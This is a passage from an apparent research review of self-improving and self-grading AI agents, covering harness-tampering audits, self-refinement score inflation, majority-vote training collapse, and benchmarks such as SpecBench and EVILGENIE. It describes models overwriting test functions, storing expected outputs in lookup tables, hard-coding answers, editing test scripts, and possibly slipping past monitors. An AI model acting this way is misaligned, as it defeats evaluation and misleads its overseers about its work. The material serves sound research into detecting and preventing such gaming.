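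The selection rule may have accidentally limited the damage. The main experiments barred agents with perfect scores from becoming parents, and Zhang and colleagues kept the other settings unchanged. If that rule also applied to the new score, agent 114 could not have passed on its change. The rule would not have stopped an agent with a slightly less successful trick from doing so.

This does not invalidate the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because that figure came from another run and from the benchmark's own tests, which did not depend on the markers.

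### Hyperagents: opening the improvement step

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the diagnosis followed a prompt that people had written for coding tasks and that the agents could not change. The follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removed this restriction. It combines a task agent and a meta agent in a single program. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. Its first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left.

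The system can now rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, record-keeping and error handling, and change how often it calls the language model. The evaluator, the task data, the model and the number of rounds remain fixed, as does the choice of parents except in one preliminary experiment. Zhang and colleagues say they set these limits partly to prevent "evaluation gaming", and also for safety and to compare runs fairly.

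They also separated the data more carefully than in the earlier work. When judging research papers or grading mathematics, the system had access to its results on 100 training tasks, but its performance on 100 other tasks determined which agents became parents. The final score came from a third set of 100 tasks, which the agents never had access to. The researchers note that this prevents leaks from the final test but does not stop an agent from gaming the training score.

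Across five runs, the median accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected a paper rose from 0 to 71 per cent on the final test. This overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would score about 50 per cent. An existing reviewer, from the second version of the AI Scientist, scored 63 per cent. That score falls within the new system's 95 per cent interval of 59 to 75 per cent, so the new system's advantage is uncertain.

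Another experiment tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues gave each meta agent 50 rounds to improve a task agent in a new area, grading Olympiad-level mathematics, and did not let the meta agent change itself during the test. With the original meta agent, the best task agent gained nothing in the median run. With a meta agent evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, the best task agent gained 63 points. Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 62 points, while transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 10.

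This is good evidence that the improvement procedure had improved, though the size of the effect again depends on a starting score of zero for badly formatted answers, when random guessing among the four possible grades would score 25 per cent. The advantage also shrank with time. When the system could keep modifying its meta agent for 200 rounds, it reached 64 per cent from a transferred starting point and 61 per cent from the original one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

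Some of the evolved meta agents had written their own record-keeping code. One part stored each version's score and calculated whether recent versions were improving. Another kept notes for later rounds. In one note, the system recorded that a new version accepted 94 per cent of papers and was less accurate than an earlier one, and the next note described stricter criteria for rejection.

Such records can improve the search, but they can also introduce errors. The official evaluator still determines which agents become parents, so a false note does not directly change an agent's measured score. However, it can lead the meta agent to keep a useless feature or undo a good one, and later versions may inherit the note.

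### An audit of the edits

Both groups released records of their runs, which Wang and colleagues used in the audit that found early flagged edits still active in final agents. One of their two ways of classifying problematic edits is by function, according to whether the edit affects how a version runs, how its output is scored, how the system selects versions, what it records, or what it passes on to later rounds.

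The second is by the obligation that the edit breaks. There are seven obligations, which require that:

- a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it;
- a record matches what happened;
- a calculation or decision follows the prescribed procedure;
- the program stays within its permitted access;
- protected files remain intact;
- results carry the right source;
- nothing required is missing.

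The edit that overwrote an accuracy with 1.0, for example, affects recording and breaks the second obligation.

To build the test set with planted examples, Wang and colleagues took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Hyperagents system and AFlow, which searches for better sequences of model calls. The model GPT-5.6 Sol then inserted pairs of edits into these changes. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. An auditor therefore could not succeed just by recognising text written by Sol.

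When the researchers pointed to a particular edit, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was 90.4 per cent accurate at judging whether it was tampering. Finding tampering within a full change was harder, and models detected between 25 and 87 per cent of it. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna for the main audit. It detected 74.9 per cent of the planted tampering, with a false-alarm rate of 6.3 per cent. Sol detected 86.7 per cent, but cost about 30 times as much and raised more false alarms.

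Luna then read the changes from the original runs of five systems. ADAS uses a fixed program to design new agents. Wang and colleagues included ScientistOne, which carries out research but does not revise its own harness, as a borderline case. The last column of the table is calculated from Luna's false-alarm rate.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Function most often affected | Harmless edits per round that could produce this rate |
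|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running a version (42%) | 29 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Scoring (38%) | 3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) | 15 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Scoring (59%) | 20 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running a version (41%) | 5 |

### What the rates count

The false-alarm rate of 6.3 per cent applies to a single harmless edit, whereas the table's rates apply to whole rounds. If a round contains *m* harmless edits and the auditor judges each independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

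$$1 - (1-0.063)^m$$

which is 28 per cent for five edits and 48 per cent for ten. Three such edits per round would be enough to produce AFlow's entire rate. The Darwin Gödel Machine would need about 15, which seems less likely but is possible when a change spans several files.

This calculation probably overstates how common false alarms are, because Wang and colleagues designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering, and everyday edits may be easier to clear. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it has probably missed some real cases. The calculation mainly casts doubt on comparisons between systems, since a system that makes larger changes in each round gives the auditor more chances to flag something.

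Luna's test results are an uncertain guide to its performance on real edits. Sol, a model from the same family, wrote the planted examples, and Luna may recognise them more easily than problems that arise in other ways. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings on real edits by hand, but the rates in the table are Luna's own. Luna was also poor at explaining its findings. On the test set, it detected the planted edit and named the right function in 40 per cent of cases, and detected the edit and named the right obligation in 46 per cent. The breakdown by function is therefore less reliable than the overall rates.

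Even a correct finding may not be a case of gaming. Wang and colleagues introduce harness tampering as a change that raises measured performance without improving ability, but their test for a finding considers neither the model's intent nor whether the version benefited. An edit that drops an error message from a log could count as an incomplete record even if the score stayed the same or fell. So the 63.1 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine is an estimate of how often an auditor saw a broken obligation, and the share of rounds with a false gain could be much smaller.

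The location of the findings supports the same conclusion. In HyperAgents, 59 per cent of the findings concern scoring, although Zhang and colleagues placed the official evaluator outside the code that the system could edit. If that boundary held, those findings must concern other code that judges results, such as the trackers and checks that the system wrote. Edits to that code can misdirect the search without changing the official score.

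The Darwin Gödel Machine paper is less consistent about what agents could change. Its account of the method limits changes to the agent's own code, but its ethics statement gives the scope as "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses". If agents could edit the code that scored them, findings about scoring would be more serious. The recording problems that Luna flagged most often matter either way, because the diagnosing model relied on the agent's logs to propose the next change.

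Zhang and colleagues had reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, and modifications focused mainly on coding ability. The audit does not necessarily contradict them, because they were looking for harmful behaviour and memorised answers, while Luna was looking for any broken obligation, including those broken through carelessness. A sloppy but useful change could pass their review and still fail Luna's.

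The findings also accumulated. Wang and colleagues counted the flagged edits still active in the best agent at the end of each run and found an average of 5.2 in HyperAgents, 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. The information released for ADAS was not enough to reconstruct its lineages. The figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine rests on little data, since its 166 findings at 1.18 per round imply about 140 rounds, less than two full 80-round runs.

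An agent may inherit an edit that did not help it. At 1.18 findings per round, three ordinary changes would introduce about 3.5 findings, which the best agent could inherit along with the improvements that led to its selection. To find out whether selection had favoured the flagged edits, researchers could undo them one at a time in the final agent and measure its score again. If undoing an edit lowered the official score but left performance on unseen tasks unchanged, the edit had inflated the score by exploiting the evaluation; if neither changed, the edit had only been inherited alongside useful ones.

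## Models that grade their own work, 2024 to 2026

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, benchmarks with known answers determined which agents became parents. Many tasks have no such benchmark. Nobody can write a test suite for a good essay, and the answers to hard mathematics problems may not be available. A simple alternative is to let the model grade its own output, but the evaluator is then likely to share the mistakes of the system it evaluates.

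### An essay and its grader

Self-refinement is the simplest arrangement of this kind. A language model writes something, criticises and scores it under a different prompt, then rewrites it under the original prompt. The model does not change, so this is not strictly self-improvement, but it shows what happens to the grades when a model scores its own work.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran this loop for five rounds on 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. Either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was used as both author and judge. In each round, the judge gave written feedback and marks out of ten, using a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, details and style, and the author then rewrote the essay. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays by the same rubric.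 Three of them marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human markers gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric.

Pan and colleagues present the gap only in graphs, but they print a GPT-3.5 example that shows how marks could rise. After the first rewrite of an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team, the judge gave it 7 for depth and suggested exploring how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The next version changed some wording and added two sentences saying that the experience shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The mark for depth rose to 9, although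 the rubric reserves 9 and 10 for reflection that presents ideas in an original way, and the new sentences do little more than repeat the judge's request. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the mark for details fell from 9 to 7, so the marks were noisy as well as generous.

### What the author and judge had both seen

A separate copy of the judge marked each version without the earlier drafts and feedback, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore did not come simply from using GPT-3.5 to mark GPT-3.5's prose.

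The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's marks diverged from the human marks, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though this was more history than in the setting where both saw one, so the length of the history alone cannot explain the pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way. This is plausible, but with only 23 essays in each setting, the study could have missed a real gap when the histories differed.

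GPT-4 also gave its own essays inflated marks, but to a lesser extent, and the human marks for its later versions rose.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much six models inflated the scores they gave their own translations. Each model refined its translations for ten rounds. Scores ranged from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation, and self-bias was the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the examples. As a check, one graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English examples by hand, from before the first refinement and after the tenth.

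| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

According to the student's scores, none of the three models had measurably improved its translations. One original sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's translation said that four rats without diabetes had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this at −11. After two refinements, GPT-4 had changed some wording, but the translation still said the rats had developed diabetes. GPT-4 now gave itself a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

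Some of the growth in self-bias may come from how Xu and colleagues selected refinements. They kept one only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which favors refinements the model happened to overrate. This effect cannot explain the inflation in the essay experiment, where each new essay replaced the last regardless of its score.

Self-refinement can also improve a model's output while leading the model to overestimate the improvement. In another task, the models had to write a text that included about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 included them all in about 2 per cent of its texts at first and in 20 per cent by around the fifth round, but its estimate of its progress rose much faster.

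### From grades to training

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to a prompt and rates them, and is then trained to make the responses it rated highly more likely. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists the technique among methods in which models learn by judging their own responses. A mistaken preference can persist because the retrained model writes and judges the next set of responses.

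Another method replaces the judgement with a vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem many times and treated its most common final answer as correct. The reward for a response *y* is

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is the most common one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded responses more likely. The method relies on a model's most common answer being right more often than one picked at random. If the model learns to give its most common answer every time, its accuracy should rise.

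### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a shop raises a price of 100 pounds by 20 per cent and then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. The final price is 96 pounds, but it is easy to assume the two changes cancel out. If a model works out the final price ten times and answers 100 six times, 96 three times and 80 once, a majority vote selects 100 as the correct answer.

Shafayat and colleagues used a training algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. The algorithm makes a response more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below.

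| Final answer | Responses | Reward from the vote | Difference from the others | Reward from an answer key | Difference from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (wrong) | 6 | 1 | +0.44 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 96 (right) | 3 | 0 | −0.67 | 1 | +0.78 |
| 80 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |

The vote gives an average reward of 0.6, although only three of the ten answers are right. It also discourages the correct answer just as strongly as the stray answer of 80. If the model later answers 100 all ten times, its average reward is 1.0 and its accuracy is zero. Every reward then equals the average, so this question no longer provides a signal that could correct the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that training on the vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

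Reinforcing wrong answers in this way would not by itself make the model worse overall. Suppose the model's single answers are right on 45 per cent of questions and its most common answers on 60 per cent. If it learned to always give its original most common answer, its accuracy would rise to 60 per cent and its average reward would be 1.0. But a model that answered "1" to every question would earn the same reward, because its answers would always agree, even though almost all of them would be wrong.

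### The rise and the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with 32 responses per problem. Its peak accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on was about double that of the original model. With two of the three training collections, its peak roughly matched that of a model trained with the true answers.

The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy again rose at first about as fast as it did with the true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached with the true answers, and then collapsed. With the true answers, accuracy kept improving slowly.

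The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, and the model's output diverged sharply from the original model's. After 1,200 steps, it was producing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. The smaller model collapsed on an easier set of problems too, when trained for more than two passes through them.

A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model trained by majority vote on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model calculated the correct mass of 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 after deriving the right formula for the speed of a wheel. Both responses earned the full reward because the vote counted only final answers, which were all 0.

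The size of the training set also seems to matter. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, it came to answer nearly every problem the same way on each attempt, but its accuracy held up. They conjecture that the votes became unanimous before the model could learn to give the same answer to every problem, and that the training signal then disappeared. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a less favourable result with another Qwen model on the same competition. Agreement rose much faster than in training with the true answers, but accuracy did not rise with it.

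Accuracy on the competition tests did rise early on, but the votes may not account for all of the improvement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* calls it an open question when training without labels works, and cites studies in which gains came from spurious rewards or from test problems in the training data.

### Remedies for the collapse

The most direct remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, with their true answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same training step as accuracy on the other tests, so it could be used to decide when to stop. The method works because it checks the model against true answers, so it is no longer purely self-judged.

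The researchers also tried using fixed votes, collected from the original model before training. Training became much more stable, and the method performed about as well as the one with changing votes. Some of the stored answers were wrong, but the model could no longer change them to match its own output. Answering 1 to everything would earn a reward only where the stored answer was 1. The result suggests the changing target contributed more to the collapse than the wrong labels did.

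Another remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The researchers selected these either with the true answers or, without any labels, by how often the original model's answers matched one another. Neither method led to a collapse within three passes, and both performed comparably to training on all of DAPO with the true answers. The average reward quickly settled at about 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse.

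*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports more stable results from a method that also uses rephrased versions of each question, which makes it harder to earn a reward through an accident of wording. Accuracy stayed steady on three Qwen models with this method, while it fell sharply with ordinary majority voting. The experiments don't guarantee stability, because a model that gives the same answer to everything also gives it to every rephrased question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly notes that other refinements of voting reduce the tendency to confirm errors but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

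### A test function that the model could overwrite

A model can also control the verdict on its own work when the evaluator is a set of real tests. In one set of experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems from LeetCode. The evaluator called a function named run_tests, which held the tests. The evaluator loaded this function before running the model's code, so any function with the same name in the model's answer replaced the original. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

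The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it failed the real tests but passed the model's own version of them. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run with the loophole, the model learned to hack, usually within 80 to 100 training steps. In the final evaluation, 79 per cent of answers were hacks, and another 14 per cent were correct but still replaced the test function. The evaluation varied the function names, so the model had not just memorised one. A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

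Some of the replacement functions returned without testing anything. Others checked only a few cases whose answers the model had written into its solution, or printed the results without comparing them with the correct ones. All of this is evaluator tampering, which reinforcement learning encouraged because it earned the same reward as a correct program.

The researchers then added monitors to flag suspected hacks during training. For each flagged answer, the researchers either subtracted a penalty from its reward or screened it out so that the model did not learn from it. With a perfect monitor, which compared each answer with the real tests, the penalty reduced hacking to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Neither made the model worse at programming. Screening was slightly less effective, probably because the model could still earn rewards for correct answers that also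 replaced the test function, and so kept practising the replacement.

Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10 per cent of the time, one of the three runs with a penalty learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15 per cent. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, was right only about 80 per cent of the time, yet none of the penalty runs that used it learned to hack. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught most hacks. Using it to penalise the model prevented hacking but somewhat reduced programming ability. When it was used for screening, two of the three runs learned to hack.

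The size of the penalty helps explain the failure with the 90-per-cent monitor. A correct program earned 3 points and a properly formatted answer earned 0.5, while the penalty took away 3 points. If the monitor missed one hack in ten, the average reward for a hack was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but incorrect program scored 0.5. Hacking therefore still scored higher than an honest attempt on problems the model could not solve. A penalty above about 3.3 points would have removed this advantage, ignoring false alarms.

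In the runs where the model learned to hack despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of them, the answers grew unusually long, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long answers. This could mean the model was learning to get past the monitor, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which encourages hacking during training and then removes the encouragement for the final test. The model is meant to associate hacking with the encouragement and stop when it is gone. The method gave only partial protection, and results varied greatly between runs.

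The researchers created the loophole deliberately, so these experiments show how readily a model can find one during training but don't measure how often real training environments contain one. The experiments used one small model and usually three runs per setting, so the comparisons between monitors are only suggestive.

### A gate for new evaluators

A fixed evaluator prevents a system from changing its own standard, but the system may learn to exploit the evaluator's flaws or outgrow it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, first released in June 2026, that improves its evaluators along with its agents. The system adds evaluators to the task agents and meta agent of Hyperagents, and the meta agent can edit them all. The scoring and control code remains fixed.

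The search runs in stages called epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator judges the agents' work while new evaluators evolve as challengers. The system tests the challengers on held-out examples with objective or human labels. A paper reviewer, for example, has to predict whether conferences accepted real papers, and a proof grader has to match the marks that people gave to proofs. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on these examples. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it doesn't compare a lenient reviewer's scores with a strict one's.

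The comparison also allows for luck. For an evaluator that has judged *S* examples correctly and *F* incorrectly, the system uses a cautious estimate of its accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+F)$$

A challenger that gets 9 of 10 examples right has a cautious estimate of about 0.64. A current evaluator that gets 80 of 100 right has an estimate of about 0.73, so it is not replaced, despite its lower raw score. Iacob and colleagues also show that if every estimate is within some margin of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, a replacement can be worse than its predecessor by at most twice that margin.

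This gate blocks the kind of drift that occurred in majority-vote training. A reviewer cannot be promoted just by agreeing with the writers that evolve alongside it, because the anchor's labels do not depend on the writers.

### What improved, and who judged it

In the coding experiments, the agents had real tests, and the evolving reviewer supplied an additional score. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar search with fixed evaluators. The two searches did about equally well with equal computation, but the baseline then stopped improving. The reported percentages all fit a test of 112 attempts. If so, the agents differ by eight successes, which chance could produce. On Polyglot, the gap was smaller, at 71.7 against 69.9 per cent, though the new system used less computation.

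Papers and proofs are a harder test of the idea, because the agents that write them have no ground truth of their own to be checked against. The gate checks that a reviewer agrees with human decisions on existing papers, but not whether it judges the system's new papers correctly.

Iacob and colleagues scored the papers with a panel of four automated reviewers, one of which was the AI Scientist's. The average acceptance rate rose from 21.8 per cent for the baseline writer to 38.8 per cent for a new writer found with roughly equal computation, and to 40.5 per cent for the best new writer, which took about five times as much computation to find. All four reviewers accepted more of the new papers, so the gain did not come from a single reviewer. But their acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5 to 86 per cent. No humans reviewed the papers, so the evidence shows only that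 the writer became better at producing papers that automated reviewers accept, including some reviewers it had not trained against.

The choice of judge mattered even more for Olympiad-level proofs. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the grader that evolved in the same search, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The evolved prover also earned full marks less often, on 48.3 per cent of proofs against 55.0 per cent. The average scores had standard errors of about 0.4 points, so these results do not establish which prover is better.

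The experiments also tested a way to correct a reviewer's bias towards machine-written papers. The baseline's reviewer accepted such papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Each time the new system replaced its reviewer, the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted became test cases, and challengers earned credit for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted 32 per cent of the human-written papers and 29 to 31 per cent of the machine-written ones.

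This reviewer still matched the human decisions on 80 per cent of the human papers, but it was less accurate than the baseline's reviewer. Its equal acceptance rates do not prove that it was fair, since they would be correct only if the two groups of papers were equally good. Nobody had established that the papers in the added test cases deserved rejection. Adding these cases meant that the gate no longer depended only on ground truth, because the system's own earlier verdicts had determined which papers counted against a challenger.

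## How often it happens: measurements on held-out tasks in 2026

Most of the cases so far show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The audit of harness tampering came closer to measuring a rate, but it counted suspicious edits rather than false gains.

Other researchers have counted false gains directly by letting an agent optimise against visible tests and then scoring the result on hidden ones. The rates they report depend heavily on what the hidden tests contain and how far the hidden score must fall below the visible score to count as gaming.

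### Fast in the test, no faster in use

Weco AI, a company that builds agents for optimising code, reported some of the highest rates in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study that appears as an appendix to *SpecBench* by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026). *SpecBench* uses "reward hacking" to mean gaming.

The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in the same search program. At each of 100 steps, the model proposed edits to a piece of code, ran the visible evaluation and continued from promising versions. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, the visible score was a kernel's speed when run by itself. The hidden score was the training speed of a full neural network that used the kernel. A run counted as gaming if the kernel was faster than the original by itself but either didn't speed up training or failed in the full network.

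They also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. Here the agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, while the hidden score covered the full private set.

By this criterion, 73.8 per cent of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8 per cent of the ALE-Bench ones were false gains. Both figures pool runs with and without a self-critique step. Without it, the rates were 78.5 and 44.1 per cent, divided among the models as follows:

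| Model | False gains on KernelBench | False gains on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The ALE-Bench figures are rough, with a reported spread of up to 19 points either way. The model with the highest rate on kernels had the lowest rate on the contest problems, so the table does not rank the models in general.

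An honest kernel can also meet the criterion. When an operation takes up a share *f* of training time and a kernel makes it *s* times as fast, training as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose an operation takes 2 per cent of training time and a sound kernel makes it 1.5 times as fast. Training then speeds up by a factor of 1.007. If the measured factor varies by about 1 per cent between timings, roughly a quarter of such kernels would appear to give no speedup and would count as reward hacking. These numbers are invented, but many of the tasks involve single operations inside much larger networks.

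Zhao and colleagues also mention edits that look more like exploits, such as switching off the calculation of gradients, which a network needs for training, or writing a kernel that works only for a few array sizes. They do not report how many of the false gains were of each kind. A kernel without gradients is hard to classify anyway. It passes the visible test but is useless for training, and whether the agent or the task description is at fault depends on what the agent knew about the kernel's purpose.

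On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a hidden gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100. The researchers think that early steps capture most of the legitimate improvements and later ones increasingly select exploits. The gap may also have grown partly because a task can show a false gain only once some kernel has beaten the original in the visible test, and fewer tasks will have reached that point after 10 steps. Separating the two effects would require knowing what share of the visible gains was false at each step.

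The researchers then tested whether self-critique helped. At some steps, the model reviewed the history of its search and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Any warning went into its later prompts.

| When the model reviewed its search | False gains on KernelBench | False gains on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
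| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviews after 15 per cent of steps helped with kernels, but reviews after 10 or 20 per cent did nothing. There is no obvious reason for the difference, so the result may be partly luck. Reviewing each new best score cut false gains on kernels by 19 points but raised them on the contest problems by 21. The reviews gave the model no new information about the hidden tests, and the search kept selecting by the visible score.

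### Full marks for half a database

SpecBench, from May 2026, uses larger programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete piece of software from a written specification. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines of code, for a parser for JSON (a common data format), to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system.

The visible tests check one feature at a time, while most hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may do all three in one query. The measure of gaming is the gap between the shares of tests passed:

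$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

A reference program passes both sets for every task, so a perfect score is possible.

The researchers carried out about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Visible scores were close to perfect almost everywhere, but hidden scores were not. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Weaker models had larger gaps. The worst gaps also grew with program size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

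The most blatant case involved a compiler for the C programming language. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and reproduced the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had also written a real compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program, AIDE, discarded the compiler and chose the table because it selected programs by visible score.

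Such exploits were rare among the programs that Zhao and colleagues classified. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. The researchers accept that this was not deliberate. The visible score overstated what the database could do, but the database partly worked, unlike the table of stored answers.

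More thorough visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents could not build the combinations even when the tests checked for them.

A gap can also arise when nobody has optimised against the visible tests. The researchers ran SpecBench on a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected.

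They take this as evidence that reward hacking also affects development with human guidance, because the compiler's builders had relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs. But 61 of the 299 hidden tests were invalid programs, while the visible tests checked individual language features, so at least part of the gap reflects a difference in subject matter. Another 150 hidden tests came from the suite that the compiler had been built to pass. If it passed all of those, it passed only about 66 per cent of the rest, and the gap on tests that were new to it was about 31 points.

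A small gap does not show that a program is good. Some of the compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they did not work at all.

### What hidden tests miss

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) counted acts of gaming instead of false gains, and found far fewer. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held out 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten. They also checked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the finished solutions. People then reviewed the solutions these methods flagged.

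On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Codex with GPT-5 wrote expected answers into its code in 0.7 per cent of cases, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 2.1 per cent. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the test script in 0.7 per cent. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. Each agent hard-coded answers to between two and four of these (22 to 44 per cent). The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but hard-coding is an obvious alternative when an agent cannot pass honestly.

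Claude Code also produced what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions in 20.7 per cent of the clear problems. One solution computed the correct answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones, on the assumption that most large test cases had the answer 0. The researchers count heuristic solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Most failed the visible tests.

Fourteen solutions from the three agents passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic solutions, all by Claude Code, passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

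On the clear problems, by contrast, a GPT-5 judge that read the code caught every known hack and raised one false alarm. Adding the hidden tests to a judge improved detection only slightly. But only 12 hacks were confirmed, and people did not review most of the unflagged solutions, so the judge may have missed others.

The hidden tests missed these shortcuts because they were drawn at random from the same collection as the visible tests. Suppose nine in ten of the large test cases for a problem have the answer 0, and three large cases are among the hidden tests. A program that always prints 0 for large inputs then has a 73 per cent chance of passing all three. SpecBench avoids this by using a different kind of test for its hidden set, but those tests also catch programs that are merely unfinished.

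Even the random hidden tests were fairly good at the narrower task of checking whether a program works. On the clear problems, Gemini's solution was the only one classed as a reward hack that passed all of these tests, and it was correct despite the edited test script.

### A lineage in which gaming fell

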